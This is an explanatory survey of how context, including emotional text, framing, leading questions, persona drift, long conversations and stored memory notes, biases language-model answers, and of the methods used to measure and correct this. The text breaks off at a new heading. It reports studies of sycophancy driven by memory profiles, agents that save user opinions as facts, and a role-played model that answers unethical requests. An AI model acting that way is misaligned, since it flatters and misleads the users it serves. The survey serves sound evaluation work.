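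Strong steering can also make a model's output incoherent. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three raters who did not know the steering settings agreed that steering between joy and anger changed the tone as intended. Joyful text stayed fluent, but angry text became garbled profanity. A bias score from such text would be weak evidence of how anger affects bias. Steering can also change a model's tone without changing its decision. In one example from *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025), an unsteered model, a joyful one and an angry one all chose video games over board games, even though the angry one called itself "highly angry, biased, and biased".

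### A lasting state or a rebuilt one

Emotional text can affect a language model's answers without creating a "mood" that lasts after the text is gone. While the text is still in the context, it can affect each new word directly. This is enough to explain Ben-Zion and colleagues' results, because they sent the trauma account again in a separate call for each of the 20 questionnaire items. The imagined scene in the card game also stayed in the context for all 100 rounds.

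Zhang and Zhong come closer to measuring persistence. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to recognise the emotion in a user's message, and applied similar probes at different points in the model's reply. The user's emotion was still detectable hundreds of tokens (words or pieces of words) later, though the signal faded, slowly for anger and fear and quickly for joy and surprise. But the user's message stayed in the context throughout, and a sympathetic reply adds emotional words of its own. A probe would therefore find a signal whether the model carried a state forward or repeatedly processed the emotional text in its context.

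For an ordinary model, these two descriptions largely coincide. The software usually stores activations from earlier text to save time, but it could recompute them from the same text and weights. The transcript therefore determines everything in a mood of this kind. The mood can still last through a long conversation with a distressed user, because each reply becomes part of the context for the next.

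An emotional state that is more independent of the conversation has to be added to the system. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) added a stored emotional variable to an agent, and each new value depended partly on the previous one. The agent's emotional tone then changed coherently and recovered gradually after a hostile exchange. A version that recalculated emotion at each turn showed no lag or gradual recovery. This was almost inevitable for a calculation without memory, but the comparison shows that testers should look for lag and gradual recovery in products that store an emotional state separately from the conversation.

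Two experiments could test for persistence more directly. In the first, the tester deletes the emotional passage after the model's first reply but keeps the reply. If the bias remains, the wording of the reply is sustaining it, and substituting a neutral reply should remove it. In the second, the tester steers the model during its first reply, then stops steering and continues the conversation from the stored activations. The tester also gives the same transcript to an unsteered copy, which computes its activations from scratch. If the two copies then answer differently, the stored activations contain information that is missing from the text.

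Even if a mood induced by a text ends when the text is removed, the model keeps its ability to represent emotion. Zhang and Zhong's probes identified a message's emotional category, out of seven, with 76% accuracy in the pretrained version of Qwen3-8B and up to 81% after post-training, compared with 14% by chance. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) likewise found organised emotion directions in a base version of Google's Gemma that responded to emotion in natural text. Much of this structure therefore seems to come from pretraining. The Gemma study did not test whether changing those directions would change what the model writes, so it can't show that they produce bias.

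## Testing with reworded questions and hints

A question's wording can change a model's answer even when the prompt assigns no role and contains no emotional passage. *Framing* is a change of wording that leaves the facts the same. Other edits look similar but change more than the wording. The examples below all start from the sentence "Of 100 patients who have this operation, 90 survive", followed by a question about whether to operate.

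| Change | New text | What a different answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | "Of 100 patients who have this operation, 10 die" | Bias, because the facts are the same |
| Hint | "90 survive, so it sounds like the right choice" | Deference to a suggestion, which may be reasonable |
| False premise | "Since the operation carries no risk, should we go ahead?" | Failure to correct an error |
| New information | "80 survive" | Possibly good judgement |

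A tester can treat a changed answer as bias without further argument only when testing framing. A hint can be real evidence, since a doctor who asks "Could this be myocarditis?" may have a reason to suspect it. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) similarly argues that if two paraphrases can legitimately mean different things to a reader, different answers don't show that the model failed.

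### Checking that two wordings are equivalent

*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a vote in two ways. In the first wording, anyone who chooses A survives, and anyone who chooses B dies if less than 50% of people choose B. In the second, those who chose B die if more than 50% choose A, and everyone survives if more than 50% choose B. A tester can check whether the two wordings are equivalent by listing every possible case and working out the result under each.

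| Voter's choice | Share choosing B | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Below 50% | Survives | Survives (implied) |
| A | Exactly 50% | Survives | Not covered |
| A | Above 50% | Survives | Survives |
| B | Below 50% | Dies | Dies |
| B | Exactly 50% | Survives (implied) | Not covered |
| B | Above 50% | Survives (implied) | Survives |

In their check, Wang and Zhang counted a tie as a win for B in both versions, so they missed the gap in the second wording. The first wording also states every living human must vote, while the second doesn't mention how many people take part. These differences are probably too small to explain a large effect. A tester could remove them by writing "at least 50%" and using the same opening sentence in both versions.

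A more serious problem is that the outcome depends on other voters, who presumably read the same wording. Someone who wants to save others has more reason to choose B if many people are likely to choose it, so if the second wording makes B more popular, switching to B may be partly reasonable. The operation example avoids this problem because the patient's chances don't depend on anyone else's answer.

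Paired questions can also differ in content by mistake. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) turned questions about approving a request into questions about denying it. In one of its printed examples, about a security clearance, the applicant has good character references in the first version and poor ones in the second. Refusing the clearance is more reasonable in the second version, so a different decision between the two wouldn't show a framing effect.

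### A large effect from one pair of wordings

Wang and Zhang gave 82 models from 11 families each wording of the vote 20 times, in fresh sessions, and classified the 3,280 responses. The models chose B in 4.3% of responses to the first wording and 68.8% of responses to the second. The 14 Claude models chose A in every usable answer to the first wording and B in every usable answer to the second.

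DeepSeek's models moved only from 25% to 35%, which was not statistically significant. But the study included just three of them, and repeats at the low temperature used (0.1) tend to be nearly identical, so the result is weak evidence that DeepSeek's models resist framing in general.

The study tested 82 models but only one pair of wordings. Another pair might have produced a much smaller effect, or one in the opposite direction. The study also didn't include plain paraphrases of each version, which would have shown how much the answers change when the emphasis stays the same.

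An exploratory comparison suggests that reasoning may reduce the effect. Between the two wordings, the share choosing B rose by about 76 percentage points among responses without visible reasoning and by about 25 points among those with it. But the two groups may have come largely from different models, so reasoning may not be the cause of the smaller rise.

Wang and Zhang warn that their study is observational and can't show which kind of training caused the effect. The model families differ in training data, architecture and post-training all at once. Finding the cause would require comparing versions of the same model from different stages of training.

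*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether more information removes a framing effect. The models chose a safe option more often when the text described lives saved than when it described the same outcome as lives lost. Before choosing, they could view up to four of seven cards with further details, but this rarely removed the effect, and two models kept gaps of 28 to 66 points between the two wordings. The study used only models that answer directly, citing earlier evidence that reasoning models are largely insensitive to gain-loss wording.

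Students who opened at most one card showed a 19-point gap, while those who opened more showed no clear gap. The students chose how many cards to open, and those who opened more may have been more careful to begin with, so this doesn't prove that information helps people more than models.

### Questions that suggest an answer

Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Framing QA*, tested questions that point towards a particular answer. They wrote 54,756 questions about 756 fixed cases in law, medicine, finance and household robotics. In one legal case, a person wants to sue a national chain whose local shop has closed, and the correct category is "courts" rather than "consumer". The questions push the model at three nested levels:

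| Level | What the question adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The name of an option | Is this a consumer question? |
| Propositional | A premise offered as grounds for the answer | Is this a courts question, based on the customer's complaint about the shop? |
| Global | Both a premise and the name of an option it supports | Given the customer's complaint about the shop, is this a consumer question? |

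The propositional and global levels add a premise, so they are closer to hints than to framing as defined above. Even a root-level question such as "This is a consumer question, right?" reveals what the asker believes. A wrong answer still counts as an error, because the right category depends only on the case. The yes/no questions also had negated versions, with the correct answer reversed, so a model couldn't score well just by agreeing.

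The researchers tested nine open models with 3.8 to 70 billion weights on the text questions. Accuracy was 55–62% on neutral multiple-choice questions, 70–90% when the question favoured the right option, and 48–62% when it favoured a wrong one. The wording affected some models much more than others. At the root level, Mistral 7B scored 87.9% when the question named the right option and 27.5% when it named a wrong one. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 67.3% and 61.0%.

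Kim and colleagues also used a strict score, which gives credit for a case only if the model answers every version correctly. On multiple-choice questions, average accuracy was 48–60%, but strict scores ranged from 1.4% to 35.2%. On yes/no questions, average accuracy was 52–61%, and no model answered every version of even one case correctly. A model can therefore answer many individual versions correctly without giving the same answer across all versions of a case.

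The zero for yes/no questions is not very surprising. Each case had about 63 yes/no versions on average, and a model that was right 95% of the time, with errors scattered at random, would get all 63 right in only about 4% of cases. The models tested also scored not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

The strict score also does not distinguish inconsistency from ignorance. A model that chooses "consumer" every time gets no credit for the case, even though the wording never changes its answer. A tester should also report how often a model gives the same answer to every version, whether or not it is correct.

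At the propositional level, premises that pointed to a wrong option did little harm, and accuracy stayed between 67% and 85%. The question itself could have helped the models, since it still names the right option in the templates that Kim and colleagues list for this level. The result therefore may not mean that the models recognized the premise as misleading.

Leading questions can also help separate a social bias from a habit of agreeing, much as forward- and reverse-worded items do. For the earlier question about whether a grandfather or his grandson struggled with a phone, suppose a model answers yes to "Was it the grandfather?" 70% of the time and to "Was it the grandson?" 50% of the time. If only one of them struggled, a total above 100% suggests that the model agrees too readily, while the 20-point difference suggests an age stereotype.

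### Positive and negative wording

Lim and colleagues measured how far social bias changes between positive and negative wordings. They define *framing disparity* as

FD = *B*₊ − *B*₋

where *B*₊ is the bias score under positive wording and *B*₋ the score under negative wording. One of their tests, BBQ, is the source of the grandfather question in the anxiety experiment. In another of its questions, a man and a woman stay behind after a party, and the model has to choose who was "acting irrationally" or, in the positive version, who was calm and reasonable. These questions don't mean the same thing, but the text supports neither person in either version, so "cannot tell" is always correct.

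The main experiment covered eight open models with 3 to 14 billion weights. On BBQ, where scores run from −100 to 100 and positive scores indicate stereotyped answers, bias was on average twice as large under negative wording. The effect varied by topic, with all eight models scoring higher under negative wording for disability and higher under positive wording for social class. Training may have given the models the same tendency, but they also answered the same questions, so the questions themselves could explain the pattern.

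A second test used requests that invite a negative or positive stereotype, such as asking why women are always so emotional or why men are always so logical. All eight models gave harmful replies more often when the stereotype was positive. Lim and colleagues suggest that a stereotype is harder to recognise when it sounds like praise.

The third test used yes/no decisions and scored them in log-odds relative to a majority group. The table shows why an average can be misleading on this test and on BBQ.

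| Model and group | Positive wording | Negative wording | Average | FD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, disability (BBQ) | −13.3 | 28.1 | 7.4 | −41.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, disability (BBQ) | 0.6 | 4.9 | 2.7 | −4.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, non-binary people (decisions) | 0.244 | 0.299 | 0.272 | −0.055 |
| Gemma 3 12B, non-binary people (decisions) | 0.215 | −0.247 | −0.016 | 0.462 |

Gemma's average bias is close to zero, but the model favoured non-binary people over men when asked about approving a request and men over non-binary people when asked about denying one. Starting from even odds, a bias of 0.215 would raise the chance of a favourable decision to about 55%, and one of −0.247 would lower it to about 44%. Llama's average bias is further from zero but hardly depends on the wording.

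Larger models were not always steadier. Llama 3.3 70B scored −0.8 on disability questions with positive wording and 38.2 with negative wording.

### How the DeFrame correction works

DeFrame tries to make a model's answers fairer and more consistent by having it consider the opposite wording. It takes four calls to the model for each question:

1. The model answers the original question.
2. It rewrites the question with the opposite wording, changing "irrationally" to "reasonably", for example.
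3. It writes a short guideline for answering both versions consistently and without stereotypes.
4. It checks its first answer against the guideline and revises it if necessary.

On BBQ, this reduced framing disparity by 92% and the bias score by 93% on average. These figures probably overstate how well the correction would work elsewhere. The third step's instructions require the guideline to recommend an answer such as "cannot determine" when evidence is lacking, and Lim and colleagues used only BBQ questions for which that answer was correct. They didn't test whether the correction makes models too reluctant to answer when the text does identify the right person.

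Much of the gain came from asking the model to check its answer. For Llama 3.1 8B on disability questions, the bias score fell from 7.0 to 1.5 with that step alone, to 0.5 when a guideline was added, and to 0.2 with the full method. But checking alone didn't reliably make answers consistent. On gender questions, the same model's framing disparity went from −3.9 to −5.1 with checking alone, and to −2.5 with the full method.

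The method did less well on the other tests. For requests that invite a stereotype, framing disparity fell from 5.4 to 0.4 points in Llama 3.2 3B but only from 3.3 to 2.9 in Mistral 7B. On decisions about women, the disparity grew in size in three of the eight models, including Llama 3.1 8B, where it rose from 0.036 to 0.126. Anyone who uses the method should therefore measure the disparity again on their own task.

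### Decisions with the same facts

*Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested three kinds of frame in moral dilemmas, medical triage, court cases and conflicts between personal obligations. *Value-tinted narration* retells the situation to emphasize a value such as security, *temporal framing* stresses short-term or long-term consequences, and *vividness* makes the language more dramatic.

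The paper reports that 28.6% of decisions changed on average under these frames, which is also its figure for Llama 3.1 8B. The other two main models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, changed 21.9% and 32.3% of their decisions. All three models' rates include decisions that would have changed under any rewording.

To measure this, Hwang and colleagues added plain paraphrases as a baseline, like neutral filler. Value-tinted narration changed decisions about 21 percentage points more often than the paraphrases did, and temporal framing about 9 points more often. On average, vividness changed no more decisions than paraphrasing did.

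The value-tinted frames also favoured whichever option the model had not initially chosen. This is a good way to test how easily a model's choice can be changed, but ordinary users' wording would sometimes support the model's first choice, and so would probably change fewer decisions.

Some of the reworded texts also seem to change the facts. In one example, the original describes a disaster that "might" end civilisation and an action that would prevent it. The reworded version makes the disaster certain and the action the only way to stop it. In another, money for a community's "immediate needs" becomes money for its "enduring needs". The language model that checked the texts gave both examples full marks. Changes like these could give a model a good reason to change its decision, so part of the 21-point effect may not be bias.

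The correction, VALIGN, combines an instruction with steering. The instruction is to step back from urgency and emotional pull and decide by core values. The steering pushes the model's activations towards a direction taken from the model's own description of its values, and removes the directions most affected by temporal and vivid wording. With VALIGN, the share of changed decisions fell from 28.6% to 13.2% in Llama, from 21.9% to 18.2% in Mistral and from 32.3% to 21.1% in Qwen.

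The parts of the correction depend on one another. Without the step that removes directions, temporal framing changed Llama's decision 45.6% of the time, compared with 30.2% for the uncorrected model. A low rate doesn't by itself show better judgement, because a model that ignored most of the text would also rarely change its decision.

Asking the models to be objective, or to explain their reasoning before deciding, raised the rates above 50%. This seems to conflict with Wang and Zhang's result for visible reasoning, but Hwang and colleagues used small models and allowed only short explanations. They note that such instructions also shift the original answers, so the higher rates may partly reflect the instructions rather than the frames.

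### Sensitivity as a lasting property

In a framing effect, the wording of a question may bias a particular answer, and rewording the question can remove that bias. But if the same kind of wording consistently sways the model in the same direction, the model has a lasting conditional disposition, just as glass is fragile even when nobody drops it.

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) offers evidence that a bias can stay steady when prompts are reworded. It compared seven models' advice on high-stakes choices when the same probabilities were described as gains or as losses. The wording affected every model, though by different amounts. The researchers then tested three model families with conversational prompts in place of the fixed templates. The average shift in the riskiness of the advice between loss and gain wording was 0.363 on the study's scale with either style. The advice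 changed category in 36.8% of matched comparisons with the templates and 34.2% with the conversational versions, both well above the variation between repeats of the same prompt.

*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) treats changes caused by superficial rewording as a failure of parallel-forms reliability, meaning that supposedly interchangeable versions of a test give different scores. This makes sense when the changes have no consistent direction. If they consistently go one way, averaging over wordings gives a steadier score but hides a tendency that users will still encounter.

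The share of changed answers doesn't distinguish between these cases. In this invented example, two models each answer 100 questions, worded once as gains and once as losses.

| | Riskier under loss wording | Riskier under gain wording | Unchanged | Share changed | Net shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model R | 30 | 0 | 70 | 30% | +30 points |
| Model S | 15 | 15 | 70 | 30% | 0 points |

Model R consistently tends to advise more risk when the text mentions losses. Model S's advice changes just as much, but in no overall direction. Some of its changes may be random, and others may depend on the particular question. Repeating the questions would help separate the two.

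A tester comparing two wordings should report the bias score under each, the average of the two scores and the signed difference between them. The tester should also report the share of answers that changed, alongside the shares that changed under plain paraphrases and exact repeats. For more than two wordings, Lim and colleagues use the gap between the highest and lowest scores. That gap tends to grow with more wordings, so a fair comparison between models requires the same wordings for each.

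The confidence interval for the difference should include uncertainty from the choice of questions as well as from random variation in the answers. Lim and colleagues' interval for Llama 3.2 3B on disability, −41.6 to −41.2, is too narrow to include the uncertainty from using 778 particular questions.

The average should also reflect how people will use the model. If a share *w* of questions has positive wording, the expected bias is

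*wB*₊ + (1 − *w*)*B*₋

When half the disability questions have negative wording, Llama 3.2 3B has an average bias of 7.4. If 80% of users' questions had negative wording, the average would be 0.2 × (−13.3) + 0.8 × 28.1, or about 19.8. That is well over twice as much bias, with no change to the model's weights.

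## Testing over long conversations and stored memory

A leading question can bias the next answer, and it stays in the context for every later answer in the conversation. A tester therefore has to check whether the bias fades once the conversation moves on, and whether stored memory carries it into the next conversation.

### Drift along the Assistant Axis

Some conversations move a model away from its usual manner as an assistant. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured this movement inside three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They first had each model play 275 roles, such as an editor, a jester and a ghost. Five system prompts per role and 240 questions gave 1,200 replies for each role, and the researchers kept those that another language model judged to be in character. Averaging the model's activations over these replies gave a *role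 vector*, a list of numbers representing that role. They computed the same kind of average for 1,200 replies in which the model behaved normally. The Assistant Axis, *v*, is the difference:

*v* = (average for normal replies) − (average of the role vectors)

A reply's position on the axis is the projection of its activations onto *v*. A high position means the model is working much as it does by default, and a low position means it is closer to playing a character.

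The researchers then ran 100 simulated conversations in each of four areas, with up to 15 turns per conversation (a turn is one user message and the model's reply). The models stayed near their usual position when the user wanted help with coding or writing, but drifted far from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. The pattern was the same with three different language models playing the user, though real people might behave differently.

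A model's distance from its usual assistant persona is only a rough guide to bias. The roles of angel and demon moved a model about equally far from its default, but the demon role led to more harmful answers. Overall, answers still tended to be more harmful when the model was farther from its default (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52), and keeping activations within their normal range, known as activation capping, reduced harmful answers. Drifting conversations are therefore a good place to test for bias, but the bias still has to be measured directly.

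Models may be less stable in longer coding sessions than Lu and colleagues' results suggest. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models unrelated personal questions, such as their favourite programming language, at various points in a real session of 1,242 user turns. After neutral filler of the same length, a model would typically say it has no preferences, but after the real session it might choose Python. The session lowered the score for sounding like an assistant by at least 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 3 in 17 of the 23 models.

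Lu and colleagues measured activations during ordinary coding replies, while Ding and colleagues measured answers to personal questions asked after the coding. A model could stay close to its default while fixing a bug and still answer a personal question less cautiously. The drift appeared by the first measurement, and shuffled text or a session from another project caused about as much of it, so it doesn't seem to depend on the history of a particular project.

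### Whether drift has momentum

Lu and colleagues concluded that a model's position relative to its default depends mostly on the user's latest message rather than on where the model was before. In their tests, the latest message alone explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position in its reply, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply.

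This suggests that momentum is weak, but Lu and colleagues note that each user message depends on the conversation so far. Someone who writes "You're the only one who understands me" at turn 12 is responding to 11 earlier replies. The latest message can therefore predict the model's position partly because it reflects the history.

The 10% figure is also hard to interpret by itself. Suppose a model has no momentum, so its position depends only on the latest message, and positions at successive turns have a correlation of *r*. In the simplest case, the latest message explains all of the variation in position but only (1 − *r*)/2 of the variation in the changes from turn to turn, which is 10% when *r* = 0.8. The figure can therefore be low just because people tend to stay on one subject.

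One of Lu and colleagues' case studies counts against strong momentum. They told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, which moved it far from its default. Ordinary requests for explanations then brought it back, although the role instruction was still in the context. When the user later asked how to get a fake passport, the model refused in half the runs, whereas it had answered the earlier unethical requests in every run.

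A stronger test keeps the latest message the same and changes only the history. Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Small Talk* with four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and simulated users who revealed more or less about themselves. In one comparison, the user either made small disclosures throughout or built up to a vulnerable one and then returned to small ones. After the vulnerable disclosure, 38 combinations of model and behaviour differed between the two versions. Four small disclosures later, 30 of these differences were still detectable, and the median effect had fallen to 58% of its original size.

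Some of that fall may not be real. The researchers followed only differences that were significant at the start, which favours differences that chance has exaggerated, and these tend to shrink when measured again. Persistence also isn't always a fault. After a user had mentioned panic attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol brought them up again several turns later, when the user only needed to find a project's marking guide. Some people would find this intrusive and others considerate.

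Factual questions give a clearer standard. In Shnaidman's *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026), a simulated user repeatedly insisted on a wrong answer, then withdrew the claim or told the model to ignore it. The study tested seven open models on two sets of questions and compared the probability of the wrong answer with its probability in a clean context. Instructions that left the argument in the context, such as a retraction or a request to check the answer, fully restored clean behaviour in only two or three of the 14 combinations of model and question set. Deleting the argument restored clean behaviour in all 14, as expected, since deletion recreates almost the same prompt as the clean context.

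The models had at most 14 billion weights, so newer ones may recover better. The result still matters for the removal test because telling a model to forget something doesn't remove it, and a tester who relies on such an instruction could mistake a context-induced bias for a lasting one.

How quickly such effects build up is less clear. In *AMEL* (2026), which studied how a biased history shifts a model's judgements, five turns had about as much effect as fifty. Kwok and colleagues found that the number of turns spent on deeper disclosures mattered more than the depth of the deepest one. Both results could hold if an effect builds over the first few turns and then levels off, but *AMEL* has no data for fewer than five turns.

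*Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) also reports that the influence of earlier turns varies with the kind of behaviour, being strongest for refusals and weakest for false statements, and that it disappears when the turns don't form a coherent conversation. A change of subject might therefore end an effect that would survive a neutral remark on the same subject.

### Where long conversations end up

A bias that appears late in a conversation may come from the model rather than from anything the user wrote. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had language models debate 20 controversial topics with each other for 20 turns. When a model debated a copy of itself, its replies at first resembled those of other models, then moved towards a style of its own. Claude Haiku, for example, increasingly discussed the conversation itself. The researchers call these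 end states *attractors* because conversations reach them from different starting points. In their plots, similar end states appeared across topics and repeated runs, and also when the models had no assigned side.

A score above 1 on one of the measures doesn't show that two models have separated, though the researchers treat it as a sign that they have. The score is the average squared distance between the two models' final replies, divided by the spread of one model's own replies. That distance includes the spread within each set of replies, so the score can't fall below 1. Two models with equal spread and replies centered on the same point would score 2, and four of the eight models scored below that. The plots and the differences in style are better evidence of separation.

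The study raises the possibility of a conditional disposition that emerges only as a conversation gets longer, which a test of the first answer would miss. A tester can look for one by starting several conversations from opposite positions. If they all end with the same bias, it probably comes from the model, whereas a lasting difference between them means the opening still affects the answers. Long conversations do not necessarily make views more extreme. When the models in the study were not assigned sides, they settled at different levels of support for the statements they discussed, but did not keep moving towards the ends of the scale.

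In debates between two different models, GPT-4.1 nano moved a long way towards its partner's usual end state, while Claude Haiku moved little and drew its partners towards its own style. A model that plays the user in a test may therefore pull the tested model towards its own habits. Testers can reduce this risk by using several simulated users, as Lu and colleagues did, or a fixed script of user messages.

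### Memory profiles and agreement

An influence can outlast its conversation if the service stores notes about the user. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects a model's tendency to agree. For two weeks, 38 students used a chatbot that ran on GPT 4.1 Mini, sending an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts in which a community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as too agreeable if it gave no hint that the asker had done anything wrong.

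Adding a memory profile, a set of notes distilled from the student's conversations, raised the rate of such answers by 45 percentage points in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 in GPT 4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference in GPT 5.1 or Llama 4 Scout. In the first three models, the students' full conversations had much less effect than the profiles. For example, they added only 2 points in Claude.

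The study also included unrelated conversations about facts and writing that were as long as each student's own history. In three models, this neutral filler alone made the advice more agreeable.

| Model | No context | Unrelated conversations | Student's conversations | Difference between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 points | +12 points | 3 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 points | +4 points | −1 point |
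| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 points | +25 points | 10 points |

Having any long conversation in the context could therefore account for most of the apparent effect of a student's history in Gemini and all of it in GPT 4.1 Mini. The 10-point result for Llama is less certain because Llama produced gibberish with many of the long contexts, and the researchers excluded those cases.

Content mattered more when the models explained political issues. Their explanations came closer to the student's views only when the models could infer those views from the student's history in the context.

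The prompt that introduced the memory profile also told the model to personalise its answer. Jain and colleagues note that this instruction may have contributed more to the profile's large effect than the information about the user did. Comparing the results with those for their filler can't separate the two effects, because the filler contained neither a profile nor the instruction.

### What a memory system keeps

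A comparison of chat history with stored notes helps to separate them. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, generated conversations in which a user expressed a scientific or medical misconception, or a moral norm that would excuse a wrong act. They then asked a related question in three ways: alone, after the full conversation, or with notes that one of three commercial memory systems had extracted from it. Their main measure starts from the questions a model answers correctly when asked alone. It is the share of these on which the model switches to the wrong answer that the user's belief favours. The results for GPT-5.2 were:

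| Context | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (repeated runs) | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Mem0 notes | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| MemOS notes | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Zep notes | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The first row shows how often answers switched by chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a similar jump on moral questions, from 1.6% with the full conversation to 40.2% with Mem0.

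The notes seem to do more harm than the conversation because they leave out much of what the assistant said. A full conversation includes any earlier reply that corrected the user, but Mem0's notes for a moral conversation averaged 47 tokens and mostly recorded the user's belief. GPT-5.2's rate with Mem0 was therefore almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user (43.7%) or criticised the belief (42.1%). When the user accepted the criticism, the rate fell to 6.9%.

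Bensal and colleagues also varied the stored text and the prompt around it separately. The figures below are for moral questions.

| | Minimal prompt | Memory prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 12.6% | 21.4% |
| Extracted notes | 27.7% | 31.2% |

Replacing the conversation with notes added 10 to 15 points, and replacing the minimal prompt with the memory prompt added 4 to 9. The effect of Jain and colleagues' profiles therefore probably doesn't come from the instruction alone, although the two studies used different models and notes.

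The moral results are open to the objection that someone who asks for advice may want an answer that follows their own values. Bensal and colleagues count such an answer as wrong because crowd workers strongly agreed on the moral choice. The objection does not apply to scientific and medical questions, where the notes added only about 2 points.

Some agents also select what to save in their notes. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models in two agent programs. In the first chat, a user made a dubious claim, such as that throwing things away is never the right way to declutter. In a second chat, the agent had access only to its saved notes. Later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6% where it had not. In 38.8% of runs, the note presented the claim as more authoritative than the user had, for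 example by recording an opinion as a fact.

The gap of 32.5 points may overstate the effect of the note, because an agent may be more likely to save a claim it would have gone along with anyway. Among runs of the same task, the gap was 28.4 points. A cleaner experiment would delete the note from a random half of the runs before the second chat. The newest models relied on the claim less often, but they still did so 40.8% of the time when they had saved it, compared with 16.8% when they had not.

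The effect of stored notes doesn't seem to fade as a conversation continues. In *PersistBench* (2026), which tests how models use long-term memories, Gemini 3.1 Pro's failure rate for sycophancy was 98% on single questions and in natural conversations, and 100% in conversations that changed subject. The software can put a stored note into every new prompt, whereas a remark made in the chat gets further back with each turn.

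### Why a stored bias affects only one user

Saving a note to memory adds context to a user's later prompts but doesn't change the model's weights. The note can bias every new chat the user starts, for months if nobody deletes it. Other users' prompts never contain the note, so it could affect their answers only if the developer later trained the model on the conversation.

An audit that uses new accounts would miss the bias, and a user who judges the model from a single account might wrongly conclude that everyone gets the same slanted answers. Deleting the note removes the bias for that user, but the model remains sensitive to such notes. This sensitivity differed widely between Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1.

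### A protocol for conversations and memory

A tester can measure how long a bias lasts by comparing two conversations of the same length and form, one with the suspected influence and one without.

1. Ask the test questions before the first turn and then after turns 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20. Each time, copy the conversation, ask the question in the copy and discard it, as Ding and colleagues did. The test question then can't affect the rest of the conversation.

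2. End the influence, add a neutral turn to both conversations and measure again. Repeat after three more neutral turns. Run one version that stays on the subject and another that changes it.

3. Start a new session with memory on, ask the same questions and read the stored notes, if the product shows them.

4. Start another new session with memory off, or use a new account if the product has no such setting.

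5. If memory makes a difference, replace the notes with unrelated ones of the same length and keep the prompt around them the same.

Each measurement needs several repeats. The figures in this invented example are bias scores in percentage points.

| When measured | With the influence | Neutral conversation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the influence | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| After one neutral turn | 24 | 10 | 14 |
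| After four neutral turns | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| New session, memory on | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| New session, memory off | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The effect falls from 20 points to 8 after four neutral turns in the same conversation. It rises to 15 points in the new session with memory on, which could happen if the notes recorded the influence and left out the neutral turns. The unrelated notes in step 5 would show whether those 15 points come from what the notes contain or from having notes at all.

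With memory off, the two conversations should give the same result, because neither is in the new context. A reliable difference would mean the product still carries something over, such as a hidden profile. The 10 points that remain in both columns don't depend on either conversation. They could come from a disposition, the product's system prompt or a flaw in the measure.

If the bias rises as much in the neutral conversation as in the other one during the first 20 turns, the suspected influence isn't the cause. The next step would be to start new conversations from opposite positions and see whether they end with the same bias.

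## Tracing a bias to pretraining, later training or the context

When a bias appears only in a certain context, the context may have created it or revealed a tendency already in the weights. Such a tendency could have come from pretraining or post-training. Two careful studies of this question seem to reach opposite conclusions.

### Swapping the later training

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, used a method they call cross-tuning. They trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on two collections of example answers, Tulu-2 (mostly conversations) and Flan (short tasks). They trained each combination three times, changing only the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the examples. This produced 12 models.

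They then tested the models for 32 cognitive biases by comparing responses to matched prompts. In the anchoring test, for example, the model chose what share of some equipment to allocate to a project, and one version of the prompt first asked whether it intended to allocate more than 74%. Scores ran from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no bias.

The researchers treated each model's 32 scores as a bias profile and measured the distances between profiles. The average distance was 1.18 between models with the same base model and 1.33 between models with different ones. For training collections, the averages were 1.24 and 1.28. The base model therefore mattered more, but neither grouping separated the models well. On a standard measure of separation with a maximum of 1, grouping by base model scored 0.104 and grouping by training collection scored 0.028.

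Chance also had a large effect on some biases. The three OLMo models trained on Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and +0.27 for status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are. Anyone who trained only one model of each kind could have mistaken such a difference for an effect of the data.

OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in their pretraining text, so the result doesn't show that the text is responsible. Itzhak and colleagues also trained only a small set of added weights, which might preserve more of the base model's tendencies than full training would. However, they found the same grouping in six fully trained versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B.

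### Comparing models before and after

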